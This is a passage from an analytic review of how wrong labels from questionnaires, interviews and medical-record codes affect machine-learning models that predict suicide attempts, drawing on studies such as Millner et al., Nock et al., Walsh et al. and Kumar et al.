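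The Twitter and Facebook studies have an advantage here, because their models used posts or images that people had shared before they saw the questionnaire. Those old posts are less likely to reveal that someone answered the questionnaire carelessly. Measuring the outcome later also helps, although someone who habitually exaggerates may do so both times.

### The Norwegian "false positives"

Wrong labels can also make a model's correct positive predictions count as errors. Suppose a classifier in the 10,000-person example has a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 90%, and the label errors are random. It flags about 963 of the 9,125 people labelled negative, and all of them count as false positives. But 60 of them (6.2%) are cases that the questionnaire missed. Among the people labelled negative whom the classifier does not flag, only 0.5% are missed cases, so the apparent false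 positives are about 13 times as likely to be at risk.

Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, looked for a difference of this kind in real data. In 1992, 10,832 Norwegian adolescents answered the question "Have you ever tried to take your own life", and 8.4% said yes. The researchers trained a model on 70% of them to predict that answer from their other answers to a long questionnaire. The model had an AUC of 0.886 on the other 30%. When participants were asked the same question again in 1994, 156 reported an attempt for the first time.

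The researchers then took the people who had said no in 1992 and compared those the model had flagged with those it had not. The flagged group was 2.96 times as likely to report a first attempt in 1994 when the threshold was low (a specificity of 60%), and 7.22 times as likely when it was high (97.5%). Haghish and colleagues argue that these people are "true alarms" who belong in prevention programmes, and that it is unfair to count them simply as errors.

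These results are a good reason to take the alarms seriously. The model learned from past attempts, but its scores also helped predict later ones, which is encouraging because researchers often train on one outcome when they care about another. Even so, most of the people it flagged did not report a later attempt. The study's totals suggest that roughly 2% of those who had said no in 1992 reported a first attempt two years later, and seven times that is about 14%. The 7.22 is also imprecise, with a lower confidence limit of 3.06, because at that threshold the model flagged only about 75 of the test participants who had said no, and not all of them answered again in 1994.

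The result doesn't show that the 1992 labels were wrong, because an adolescent who had never attempted suicide by then was correctly labelled negative, whatever happened later. Depression and loneliness often last, so a model that detects them will tend to flag people who get into difficulty later.

Some of the labels could still have been wrong. Because the question asks about a person's whole life, someone who denied an old attempt in 1992 and admitted it in 1994 would count as a new case, although the model would already have been correct about that person in 1992. People in the British cohort studied by Mars and colleagues did change their answers about self-harm, and the Norwegian study has no other record to distinguish new attempts from newly admitted ones. The inputs and both sets of answers also came from the same adolescents, so lasting habits of answering could account for part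 of the difference.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Computer scientists have developed many training methods for data with wrong labels, known as noise-robust learning. Each depends on some assumption about the errors.

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the common assumption that, for every possible input, the chance that a case gets a negative label and the chance that a non-case gets a positive one add up to less than 1. Most honest respondents easily meet this condition, but people who ignore the question do not. If someone says yes 70% of the time whatever the truth is, the two error rates are 30% and 70%, which add up to 1, so their label contains no information about their true status. If the inputs identify the people who answer this way, no training method can recover their true status from their answers.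 Meeting the condition isn't enough to keep a ranking correct either, since Anna and Ben both meet it.

Other methods try to find the wrong labels during training. Co-Teaching trains two neural networks side by side, each on the examples that the other fits most easily. DivideMix sorts labels into probably right and probably wrong by how badly the model fits each example, then ignores the probably wrong ones. Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones.

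Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested that assumption on photographs of ten kinds of object with known correct labels. In one dataset, unreliable classifiers produced the wrong labels. In others, they blurred or otherwise degraded the pictures before classifiers labelled them, so that the mistakes depended on the content of the image.

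| Source of wrong labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Low-contrast images | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Images with random speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |

Co-Teaching went from slightly better than ordinary training to much worse, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same. Classifiers labelled many of the speckled pictures as frogs, and only 24% of the pictures labelled as frogs showed one. These mistakes were so consistent that a network could learn them easily, so Co-Teaching kept them as reliable examples.

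When only 10% to 20% of labels were wrong, Co-Teaching did slightly better than ordinary training whatever the source of the errors. That result may not apply to the invented questionnaire. Under 6% of its labels are wrong, but the errors are concentrated in a small positive class where more than half of the labels are wrong, and the experiments with photographs did not test that situation. True cases may also be hard to fit because they are rare, so a method that discards difficult examples could discard the people whom the model is supposed to find.

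Robust training also doesn't correct wrong labels in the test data. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) observes that most research on wrong labels has tried to make models more robust and has focused less on whether the reported accuracy is valid. Islam and colleagues could measure real accuracy because they had correct labels for the test photographs, but suicide researchers who have only questionnaire answers can't.

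*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas that recover a medical test's true sensitivity and specificity from a comparison with an imperfect reference. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, three established correction methods require the reference's accuracy to be known and assume that its errors are independent of the test's. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) shows how to estimate the best AUC that any model could achieve, even from corrupted labels, but the method does not cover label errors that depend on the inputs in arbitrary ways.

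Researchers can also use the AUC formula for random errors in reverse, to estimate a model's true AUC from its measured one. For the good model in the example, this turns the measured 0.63 back into 0.80. For the model that ranks the false positives first, it turns 0.77 into 1.11, which is impossible, so the researchers would at least know that the errors weren't random. With a less extreme model, they might not be able to tell. If it reached 0.70 partly by reproducing the questionnaire's mistakes, the formula would give an AUC of 0.95, which is possible but too high. Researchers could estimate the questionnaire's error rates by interviewing some of the participants, but they would also have to check whether the people it mislabelled had unusually high or low scores from the model.

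## Questionnaire answers compared with clinical interviews and later attempts

To estimate how often a questionnaire mislabels people, researchers can question the same people again in more detail. Most such studies cover past suicide attempts, which are more clearly defined than suicidal thoughts. Other studies instead test whether people's answers predict what they do later.

### Single questions about past attempts

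Hom, Joiner and Bernert (2016), in *Limitations of a single-item assessment of suicide attempt history*, followed up 100 undergraduates who had said "yes" when a screening survey asked whether they had ever attempted suicide. Only 67 of them reported an attempt on a longer questionnaire, and 60 had made an attempt that met the CDC's definition, based on a face-to-face clinical interview. Of the other 40, seven had started to act but stopped themselves (an aborted attempt), three had been stopped by someone or something else (an interrupted attempt), and 30 had made no attempt of any kind.

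Vague wording may not explain all of this. *Using single-item measures in suicide and self-harm research* (Pendrous, 2020) reports that the longer questionnaire repeated the original question before asking for details. If so, many of the 33 students who dropped out at that stage had changed their answer to the same question, which looks more like carelessness or second thoughts than confusion about the wording. The study also can't show how many students with a past attempt had said "no", because it only followed up students who had said "yes".

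*Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* (2015) covers both kinds of error. Millner, Lee and Nock recruited 1,618 adults through two Craigslist advertisements, one about suicidal thoughts and one about "hard times". Participants answered a yes/no question about suicide attempts, then more precise questions, and described in their own words what had happened. Two teams of coders read the descriptions and decided whether each person had done something potentially harmful with some intention of dying.

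| Answer to the single question | Attempt, by the definition | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 401 | 48 | 449 |
| No | 50 | 732 | 782 |
| Total | 451 | 780 | 1,231 |

Besides the 10.7% of "yes" answers that were wrong, 6.4% of the people who said "no" had made an attempt. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so the single question gives 449 attempts instead of 451, but it mislabels 98 people. Survey answers can therefore give an accurate rate and still be poor labels for individuals.

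When the survey defined a suicide attempt and offered aborted and interrupted attempts as separate answers, the share of wrong "yes" answers fell to 4.8% and the share of missed attempts to 4.2%.

Nobody interviewed these participants, and the survey was anonymous. Someone who invented an attempt and described it plausibly would have counted as correct, so the 10.7% mainly measures misunderstanding. Hom and colleagues' 40% also includes people who answered carelessly the first time, which may be one reason it is so much higher.

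About 37% of the Craigslist participants had attempted suicide. In a general sample, where attempts are much rarer, a larger share of the "yes" answers would probably be wrong. Of the 48 people who wrongly said "yes", 43 had a history of suicidal thoughts, so the errors aren't random. This is a problem for machine learning because people with such a history probably write much like those who have attempted suicide.

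People often report suicide attempts that did not involve an intent to die. Mars and colleagues cite an American survey in which 112 of the 268 people who reported an attempt (42%) then said they had not intended to die. In an Austrian survey, 15 of 60 such people had either not intended to die or stopped before acting.

Some researchers choose labels that don't distinguish suicide attempts from self-harm without any wish to die. *Development and External Validation of a Prediction Model to Identify Suicide Attempters* describes a model for adolescents with depression. The paper counts anyone who chose "I have attempted suicide but did not really want to die" as having made an attempt, and justifies this with definitions that, unlike the CDC's, disregard intent. A teenager who chose that answer may have been ambivalent, which would meet the CDC's definition, or may have had no wish to die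 at all. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases, but an interviewer could ask about intent.

### The Columbia scale as an interview and as a questionnaire

The Columbia scale asks separately about a method, an intention and a plan, which is sensible because people disagree about what a plan is. Millner and colleagues looked at participants who had thought about suicide, had never acted on those thoughts and said they had never made a plan. Of these, 65% had thought of a method and 29% had made some kind of preparation. The full scale also distinguishes actual attempts from aborted and interrupted ones. Millner and colleagues criticize the scale on practical grounds, because it needs a trained interviewer and far fewer studies had used it than had used single questions.

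People can complete the short screening version by themselves, but it records less of that detail. Its last question covers attempts, unfinished attempts and preparations together. The ten students in Hom and colleagues' study with an aborted or interrupted attempt could truthfully have given the same "yes" as the 60 who had attempted suicide. An interviewer can ask what happened and record the difference. Still, Lissak and colleagues cited research in which the electronic screening version performed about as well as a clinician's interview, which is reassuring about its wording and format.

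Skipping later questions after a "no" is another weakness, because one wrong answer means the rest are never asked. In the British cohort that Mars and colleagues studied, about 10% of those who said they had wanted to die during their latest self-harm also said they had never had thoughts of killing themselves. Among the Craigslist participants, 332 said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves, but 46 of them (14%) then agreed that they had thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". The word "seriously" may explain some of these contradictions, and the Columbia scale doesn't use it. Still, they are a good argument against Ophir and colleagues' approach of asking about past behaviour only if someone reports thoughts. An interviewer who hears a contradiction can return to the earlier question.

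Still, interviewers don't always have good questions to ask. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a model of suicide attempt risk that relied largely on trained interviewers for its outcome data. In one sample, they asked whether the person had attempted suicide during the period when their mood was at its lowest. In another, they asked about an actual attempt made with "at least some intent to die". Unlike the second question, the first doesn't define an attempt, and it could miss one made at another time.

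### Changed answers on repeat questioning

When someone reports a suicide attempt and later reports never having made one, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Such changes are common. In a German study that Mars and colleagues list, 15 of 45 young people who had reported an attempt did not report one when asked again four years later. In a Dutch study of adults with depression or anxiety, 63 of the 274 who had reported an attempt no longer did so after two years.

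Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because people also answer differently depending on the questionnaire. In *Investigating the reliability of suicide attempt history reporting across five measures*, Hom, Stanley and colleagues gave five established measures of past attempts to 984 American service members at risk of suicide, and 35.4% answered them inconsistently.

In *Examining factors influencing the differential reporting of suicide attempt history among undergraduates*, Albury, Hom and colleagues gave three questionnaires in random order to 141 young adults who had thought about suicide, and asked the reasons for any inconsistent answers. Twelve people answered inconsistently about past attempts, which is 9% of the sample but about a third of those who reported an attempt on any of the questionnaires. The most common reasons were that nobody had explained what counted as an "attempt"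 and that the person had not read the questions carefully. Researchers can fix the first problem with better wording, but careless reading will remain a problem when people complete questionnaires unsupervised.

A withdrawn report may still be true, and the episode may have been serious. People who report consistently tend to have more severe problems, as Mars and colleagues found in their own cohort and in some earlier studies. But the service members who reported inconsistently disclosed more severe histories of suicide threats than the consistent ones, although their other symptoms were similar or milder.

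Suicidal thoughts can change over time, so a label based on one questionnaire can be correct for the period it covers but a poor guide to the rest of the year. Malone, Zhao and colleagues surveyed newly qualified American doctors before their first year of training and four times during it (*Prediction of suicidal ideation risk in a prospective cohort study*, 2021). Each survey asked about the previous two weeks. Before training, 3.0% reported suicidal thoughts. An average of 6.9% did in each later survey, but 16.4% reported them at least once during the year. Among those who had reported thoughts at the start, an average of 44.7% reported them in any later survey.

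### Anonymity and disclosure

Interviews usually reduce the number of reported attempts, but the lower number is not necessarily right, because people may hide from an interviewer what they reported on paper. In a Swedish study listed by Mars and colleagues, 66 of the adolescents chosen for interview had reported self-harm without suicidal intent on a questionnaire, and 32 of them did not disclose it to the interviewer. In a small Irish study, five of seven adolescents who had reported a suicide attempt on paper did not mention it in person. Mars and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which answer is more accurate without a gold standard.

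Of the other studies they list, one favours the interview and another the questionnaire. Among 48 American adolescent outpatients, half gave discrepant answers in a questionnaire and an interview, mostly because they had confused an attempt with suicidal thoughts or with a gesture, which an interviewer can clear up. Among 100 British adolescent patients, 20 reported self-harm on a questionnaire when the clinician's record of their assessment did not mention it, and only three had self-harm in the record that they had not reported on the questionnaire. Some of the clinicians, however, may not have asked about self-harm or may not have written the answer down.

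Mars and colleagues cite a finding that adolescents report suicide attempts two to three times as often when they are anonymous. Some of the increase probably comes from more honest answers, since anonymous teenagers need not worry that a parent or doctor will find out. But they also face no consequences for joking or answering carelessly, and both would raise the rate, so the higher figure may not be more accurate.

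*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people often disclose more sensitive information to a computer than to a clinician. Typing answers into a tablet gives patients some privacy because they don't have to say them aloud, but the hospital still knows who they are and can offer help.

Many people will disclose suicidal thoughts only if someone asks. In February 2015, Parkland Health in Dallas began screening every patient for suicide risk. *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that staff identified a risk in 0.7% of encounters in the five years before the change and in 3.5% in the five years after. In outpatient clinics, the figure rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. Repeat visits and the closure of a nearby psychiatric facility may have inflated the later figures, and a positive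 screen doesn't prove that someone is at risk. Even so, a "not at risk" label taken from the earlier records would often have meant only that nobody had asked. Detection stayed below 1% among Spanish-speaking patients, so language or culture may still have kept some people from disclosing.

### People who deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt or death

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* compares later suicide attempts and deaths with outpatients' answers to the ninth question of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Patients who reported such thoughts nearly every day were seven times as likely to attempt suicide in the next 90 days as those who reported none, and six times as likely to die by suicide. Yet a third of attempts and deaths occurred among patients who had reported no such thoughts.

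Both findings can be true because far more patients answer "not at all". The 6% who reported these thoughts on more than half the days accounted for 35% of attempts and deaths. A clinic that followed up only those patients would miss about two thirds of the attempts and deaths.

Researchers disagree about screening for suicide risk with a single question. Green (2015) recommended a full risk assessment for anyone who scores 1 or more on the suicide question of the Beck Depression Inventory, another depression questionnaire. Large and Ryan (2016), in *Clinicians Should Not Adopt a Single Self-Reported Item*, objected to using it as a screen. The outpatient figures suggest a reasonable compromise, which is to assess patients further if they answer "yes" but not to rule out risk if they answer "no".

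A patient who denies suicidal thoughts and later attempts suicide may have been hiding them, but may also have told the truth, because the thoughts can begin after the appointment and the decision to act can be sudden. Among the Craigslist participants who had attempted suicide, the median time between deciding and acting was 30 minutes. An honest "no" is a correct label for a model that detects present thoughts, but it is no use as a label for predicting attempts, even if an interview on the same day confirms it.

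### Patients' answers and clinicians' judgement in an emergency department

Nock and colleagues tested which source of information best predicts suicide attempts. Between 2015 and 2017 they recruited 1,818 adults whom psychiatric staff had seen in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital. They collected three kinds of information about each patient:

- The clinician in charge rated the chance of an attempt within one month and within six months on a scale from 0% to 100%, and answered questions about recent suicidal thoughts and behaviour.
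- The patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering 67 to 97 questions about matters such as symptoms, trauma, treatment and earlier suicidal behaviour, and taking two short reaction-time tests.
- An algorithm calculated a risk score from the patient's earlier medical records.

The researchers trained models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

| Information used | AUC for attempts within one month | AUC for attempts within six months |
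|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's self-report | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Self-report and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Adding the clinicians' assessments to a model that already used the patients' answers improved its predictions very little. The evidence that patients' answers predicted attempts better than clinicians' assessments is much stronger at six months, where the gap is 0.17, than at one month, where it is 0.09. The one-month test group included only about 45 people who had made an attempt, so luck could explain some of that gap. Nock and colleagues describe the clinicians as not much better than chance, which is fair for a score of 0.60 but rather harsh for 0.67.

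The way the researchers counted attempts may have favoured self-report. They recorded an attempt if the patient reported one in a follow-up survey, by email or telephone, or if the medical records contained a diagnosis code for one (these codes also contain errors). A patient who is open about suicidal behaviour in the emergency department is probably also more open about it six months later. If a patient concealed it both times, a prediction of low risk would look correct. The records model may have had a similar advantage for attempts that appeared in the records, but the clinicians had no such advantage. Testing the models separately on attempts found in the records would show how much this matters.

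The clinicians also had a harder task. The researchers asked them how likely an attempt would be without treatment, but many patients they judged to be at high risk then received inpatient care. If that care prevented attempts, correct predictions would have counted as mistakes. Nock and colleagues think this bias was slight because the evidence that hospitalisation prevents suicide is weak.

Loss to follow-up is also a concern, because only 61% of patients completed the one-month survey and 67% the six-month survey. The researchers gave more weight to patients who resembled those they had lost, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences. They also note that missing answers predicted attempts in earlier studies, so the people who stop responding may be more likely to attempt suicide.

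With records and only 20 answers from each patient, the model worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.77 for attempts within one month. The 29% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 65% of the attempts, and 31% of these patients attempted suicide within the month. That predictive value is high largely because about 13% of all the patients did so. In *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) considered an instrument accurate enough only if its sensitivity was above 80% and its specificity above 50%. The model could just meet that standard in this test group. Flagging the 45% of patients with the highest scores would have identified 80% of the attempts and correctly cleared about 60% of the patients who did not attempt suicide.

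Later research is more favorable to clinicians. MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* describes a 2025 study by Bentley and colleagues, who trained models on clinicians' risk assessments from patients' records. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* reports that models using all 87 items from those assessments predicted attempts within 90 days with an AUC of 0.87 for outpatients, 0.79 for inpatients and 0.76 in emergency departments. The emergency figure matches the one-month result for self-report in Nock and colleagues' study, though the patients and time periods differ. Clinicians apparently gather useful information, much of it presumably by asking the patient, but are worse at combining it into one estimate.

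### Smartphone surveys in the week before an attempt

Nock's group has since tried to predict attempts over much shorter periods. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) describes a study of more than 600 people at high risk. The adults had received psychiatric treatment in an emergency department, and the adolescents, aged 12 to 19, had been hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After leaving hospital, they could complete six short surveys a day in an app for three months, then one a day for another three. Each survey had three questions about suicidal thinking and 17 about moods. Nearly 500 people completed at least one full survey, and participants answered more than 77,000 surveys in total.

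The researchers predicted 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. Agitation was a far stronger warning sign than depression, and each extra point on its ten-point scale was associated with an 11% increase in the likelihood of an attempt. Their model also used people's behaviour, such as how long they took to open and complete a survey. Frequent surveys make sense because suicidal thoughts change quickly.

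The 75% is a sensitivity, and it means little without a false alarm rate, which Harvard FAS does not give. Flagging people at random in three weeks out of every four would also anticipate 75% of attempts. Suppose that 600 people took part for 26 weeks each, or 15,600 weeks in total, with an attempt in 200 of those weeks (an invented number). A model that correctly flagged 150 of the 200 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other weeks would produce 1,540 false alarms, about ten for every correct warning.

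Harvard FAS also doesn't explain how the researchers verified attempts, and practice in this field varies. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, another smartphone study, relied on a weekly yes-or-no question, "Did you make a suicide attempt?" A tenth of the Craigslist participants who answered "yes" to a single question of this kind had misunderstood it, though an event from the past week should be easier to classify than one from years ago.

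The announcement also gives a higher figure, 87%, for "suicide-related events", which include hospital stays meant to prevent an attempt. The study's alert system let staff step in when a participant reported high suicidal intent. If an alert led to a hospital stay, the same answers would have produced both the prediction and the event, which could inflate the 87%. The 75% may be too low, because an attempt that staff prevented would count as a false alarm. Studies should still use such alerts, because protecting participants matters more than a cleaner test.

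### First attempts among children with suicidal thoughts

Models that rely on earlier attempts can't help people who have never made one. *New AI model can predict children at highest risk* (2026), from the Australian youth mental health institute Orygen, describes the institute's model for predicting first suicide attempts during adolescence. The researchers used data on more than 600 children who were already suicidal at nine or ten. They tested 187 possible risk factors, including brain imaging, but most of the best predictors were things clinicians can measure in routine care, such as the severity of suicidal thoughts, anxiety, impulsivity and self-harm.

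All of these children had suicidal thoughts, and the model had to predict which of them would attempt suicide. This is more useful than separating suicidal children from healthy ones, but also harder. Josh Nguyen, who led the study, estimates that about a third of people with suicidal thoughts go on to make an attempt. At that rate, the researchers had roughly 200 attempts from which to learn about 187 risk factors, so testing the model on different children would be valuable.

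The model ranks only nine-year-olds already identified as suicidal, so it would leave out those who hide their suicidal thoughts.

Malone and colleagues' model predicted whether young doctors would report suicidal thoughts on a later questionnaire. Its strongest predictor was whether they had reported such thoughts on the previous one. The model had an AUC of 0.83 when tested on doctors from a later year, higher than any result in the emergency department study. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model predicts attempts, which the researchers did not record.

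### Known patients and anonymous respondents

The emergency department results don't validate labels from crowdworkers, although both depend on what people say about themselves. Nock and colleagues used patients' answers as the model's input and then checked who later attempted suicide. If patients misread the questions or lied, the predictions would usually get worse and the AUC would fall. In the Facebook studies, the answers were the labels, so a model could score well by reproducing false answers.

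The hospital patients also differ from paid crowdsourced workers. The hospital knew who its patients were, and the researchers excluded 137 people who had given no contact information. Patients in a crisis often have a reason to answer honestly, because they want help. Paid workers may be just as honest, but researchers have little way of knowing. Attempts were also common enough among the patients that a few mistaken reports would not outnumber the true ones, as they can in a general sample.

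This is why self-report can be a strong predictor in a clinic and a weak label in an anonymous survey. Recruiting people remotely isn't the decisive difference. *Predicting Imminent Suicidal Thoughts and Nonfatal Attempts* reports on 1,021 people at high risk who were recruited from around the world and questioned again after 3, 14 and 28 days, with more than 90% responding each time. The outcomes were still self-reported, but the researchers could at least compare people's earlier answers with what they later said had happened. Braithwaite, Ophir and Badian questioned each person only once.

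Anonymous answers have some value because some people will tell a website things they would never tell a doctor. But researchers can't distinguish these people from careless or dishonest respondents by their answers alone.

### What an interviewer adds and gets wrong

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. Millner and colleagues had to exclude 84 people because their written accounts had too little detail to classify or because the two teams of coders disagreed about them. An interviewer could have resolved many of those cases by asking what the person did, what they expected to happen and whether any part of them wanted to die. A conversation also shows that the respondent is a real person who understands the language, which Litman's team could establish only by inviting suspicious respondents to a video call.

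But someone who fears a hospital stay or their family's reaction has more reason to conceal suicidal thoughts from a clinician than from an anonymous form. Interviews can therefore reduce false positives while adding false negatives. Researchers who interview only the people who answered "yes" on the questionnaire, as Hom and colleagues did, will see the drop in false positives but miss the added false negatives.

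Interviewers also differ from one another, and clinical credentials do less to ensure consistency than a shared definition and practice in applying it. Millner and colleagues mention meeting clinicians, as well as patients, who wrongly called something a suicide attempt. Their own coders agreed closely on what counted as an attempt (a kappa of 0.87), but only after training with a written codebook.

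Large studies use questionnaires mainly because interviews take so much staff time. Interviewing all 1,002 participants in the Facebook study for half an hour each would have taken about 500 hours, not counting time for training, missed appointments or helping people in distress. Interviewing a well-chosen part of the sample, including people who had answered "no", would take far less time.

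## Suicide attempts in medical records

Researchers who can't interview everyone can look for suicide attempts in medical records. Nock and colleagues used records to help predict attempts, but many studies use the diagnosis codes in them as labels. Researchers using these labels don't have to rely on what someone tells them months later, but the labels still depend on whether the person went to hospital, what they told the staff and what the staff wrote down.

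### From an attempt to a diagnosis code

An attempt becomes a label only if the person seeks care, a clinician judges that they meant to harm themselves, a coder picks a code that matches the clinician's notes, and a researcher searches for that code.

Many cases of self-harm never enter medical records because the person doesn't seek care. Mars and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of adolescents who harmed themselves went to medical services. Other people go to hospital but leave before seeing a doctor. This happened in 42 of the 437 episodes of self-harm at two English hospitals described in *The Bristol Self Harm Register (BSHR) dataset* (Mummé, Redaniel and colleagues, 2026). The register's staff search emergency records for such visits, but most hospitals have no such register.

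Intent can also be miscoded. American injury codes distinguish accidents, self-harm, assaults and injuries of undetermined intent. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* that coders often choose "accident" when the notes don't make the intent clear. A suicide attempt can therefore be coded as an accident because the patient hid the intent or a busy clinician didn't ask about it.

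Even a correct self-harm code rarely shows that a patient attempted suicide. ICD-10-CM, the coding system American hospitals have used since October 2015, generally records that someone harmed themselves deliberately, but not whether they wanted to die. Shakya and Lambert point out in *Phenotype Submission* that hospitals had no billable code for self-harm without suicidal intent until October 2021.

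American health officials have revised a search definition for emergency visits that used to be called "Suicide Attempt". They considered that name inappropriate because most of the codes don't specify suicidal intent. The revised definition is called *Self Harm v1* (Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository, 2026).

The codes are much better at identifying deliberate self-harm in general. In *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding*, doctors' notes confirmed at least 90% of the self-harm codes from emergency departments. The review did not measure how many cases the codes missed.

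### Follow-up visits coded as new events

To study repeat attempts, researchers also need to know when each one happened. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for first and later visits about the same injury, but clinicians often reuse the first-visit code at a follow-up.

Simon, Ziebell and colleagues (2025), in *Do health records data accurately identify repeat self-harm after emergency department visits?*, measured the effect in a Washington state health system. Of 1,544 emergency visits for definite or possible self-harm, 643 (42%) were followed within 91 days by another first-visit code. They then read the notes for a sample of these pairs.

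| Time until the second code | Pairs found | Pairs with usable notes | Confirmed as a new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 466 | 68 | 2 |
| 2 to 7 days | 72 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 to 91 days | 105 | 43 | 43 |

If the other pairs follow the same pattern, only about 155 of the 643 were new events, and the true repeat rate was about 10%. This estimate is rough because more than half of the pairs selected for review had no usable notes. A model trained on the uncorrected codes would mostly learn to predict who returns for a check-up the next day. Ignoring every code in the first week would remove the duplicates, but also about 50 real repeats in the period when the risk appears to be highest.

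### Expert review of coded injuries

Walsh et al. (2017), in *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning*, had experts check the labels before training a model. The team found 5,543 adults with a code for self-inflicted injury in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Two suicide researchers independently read each person's record, looking for non-fatal self-injury with at least some intent to die. They agreed on 95% of the records and settled the rest by discussion.

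The researchers excluded 376 people who had died by suicide, which left 5,167. They judged that 3,250 of them (63%) had attempted suicide. The other 1,917 had harmed themselves without suicidal intent, been in an accident or had records too unclear to verify an attempt. Treating every code as an attempt would therefore have mislabelled up to 37% of these patients.

The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 500 decision trees. Its inputs included age, sex, race, diagnoses, medication, past visits and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. Walsh et al. built separate versions using records that ended at different points before the attempt. The AUC was 0.84 when the records ended seven days before the attempt and 0.80 when they ended 720 days before.

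At seven days, the model had a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 79%. These figures are less impressive given that flagging everyone would have produced a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 63%. The model also wrongly flagged 550 of the 1,917 controls.

Walsh et al. deliberately made the task hard by comparing people who had attempted suicide with others who had similar codes. When they used 12,695 randomly chosen hospital patients as controls instead, the AUC at seven days rose to 0.92. Many studies report only this easier comparison.

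The 0.84 may still be too high. Walsh et al. had no separate test group. Instead, they trained models on random resamples of the data, tested each on the full dataset and used the results to correct for overfitting. But a resample contains about 63% of the original people, so most of the people each model was tested on were also in its training data, and random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly.

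The timing of the records may also have helped the model. Records stopped before the latest attempt for people who had attempted suicide, but shortly before the last recorded visit for controls, so a control's records could include the injury that had brought them into the study. The model may have used such injuries to recognise controls, which a clinic could not do in advance.

### Uncoded histories among veterans

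Walsh et al. started from self-injury codes, so they could find false positives but not attempts that nobody had coded. Kumar and colleagues looked for uncoded cases in the records of 1,329,120 American veterans from 1999 to 2019. Only 24,625 (1.85%) had a code for self-harm or a history of it.

Positive-unlabelled learning treats people with a code as cases and everyone else as unknown, whereas an ordinary classifier would treat everyone else as non-cases. The simplest methods assume that the coded cases are a random sample of all cases, which is false if, for example, severe injuries are more likely to get a code. Kumar and colleagues' method, PULSNAR, does not make that assumption. It sorts the coded cases into groups of similar patients (14 in this study), estimates how many uncoded people belong with each group, and adds up the estimates.

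PULSNAR estimated that 8.77% of the uncoded veterans had harmed themselves at some time. A version that assumed random coding gave 1.65%, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

The researchers then checked the estimate against clinical notes. They took 97 uncoded veterans, one at each percentage point of predicted probability from 1% to 97%. Four reviewers searched the notes, which often ran to more than 500,000 lines per person, and discussed every case with a psychiatrist. They found self-harm in 39 charts, while the model predicted about 48. To correct the overestimate, the researchers lowered every veteran's odds by the same proportion, which reduces a probability of 50% to 37% and one of 10% to 6%.

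After this correction, an estimated 6.2% of veterans without a self-harm code had self-harm documented in their notes. Codes therefore captured only 23.4% of all documented histories (95% CI 17.8% to 31.5%).

The method was much less useful for identifying individuals. Among the 97 reviewed veterans, it had an AUC of 0.68, a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 50%. Kumar and colleagues explain that they designed the sample to correct the overall estimate rather than to test accuracy, and that the model used only codes, while the reviewers read the notes.

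Even for that purpose, the sample has few charts in the range that matters most. Only about ten of the 97 came from veterans with a predicted probability of 10% or less, although the average among uncoded veterans was below 9%. At least one reviewer missed the evidence in 11 of the 39 positive charts, and the reviewers disagreed about whether punching a wall counts as self-harm.

The study counted self-harm at any time in a person's life, with or without suicidal intent, and some of the uncoded episodes were attempts from before the person joined the veterans' health service. It therefore also doesn't show that codes miss three quarters of suicide attempts. Staff in that service have unusual reasons to leave episodes uncoded, because its hospitals receive money for each enrolled patient rather than for each treatment, and staff record suicidal behaviour on separate forms.

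Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2020) found far fewer omissions among recent injuries in *Estimating the Number of Self-Harm Events Not Identified by Encounter Diagnoses*. They followed outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm. They read the notes for injuries that hospitals had coded as accidental, as undetermined or without recording intent, and found 58 cases of self-harm. Adding these to the roughly 550 that already had a self-harm code would raise the total by only about 10%.

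The two results are compatible because Simon and colleagues counted injuries that clinicians had treated and coded as injuries during an 18-month follow-up, whereas Kumar and colleagues counted anyone whose notes mentioned self-harm, however long ago. The 10% figure is more relevant to a model that predicts treated self-harm in the coming months. The veterans' study raises serious concerns about models that use a lifetime history as their label.

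### Survey answers compared with hospital records

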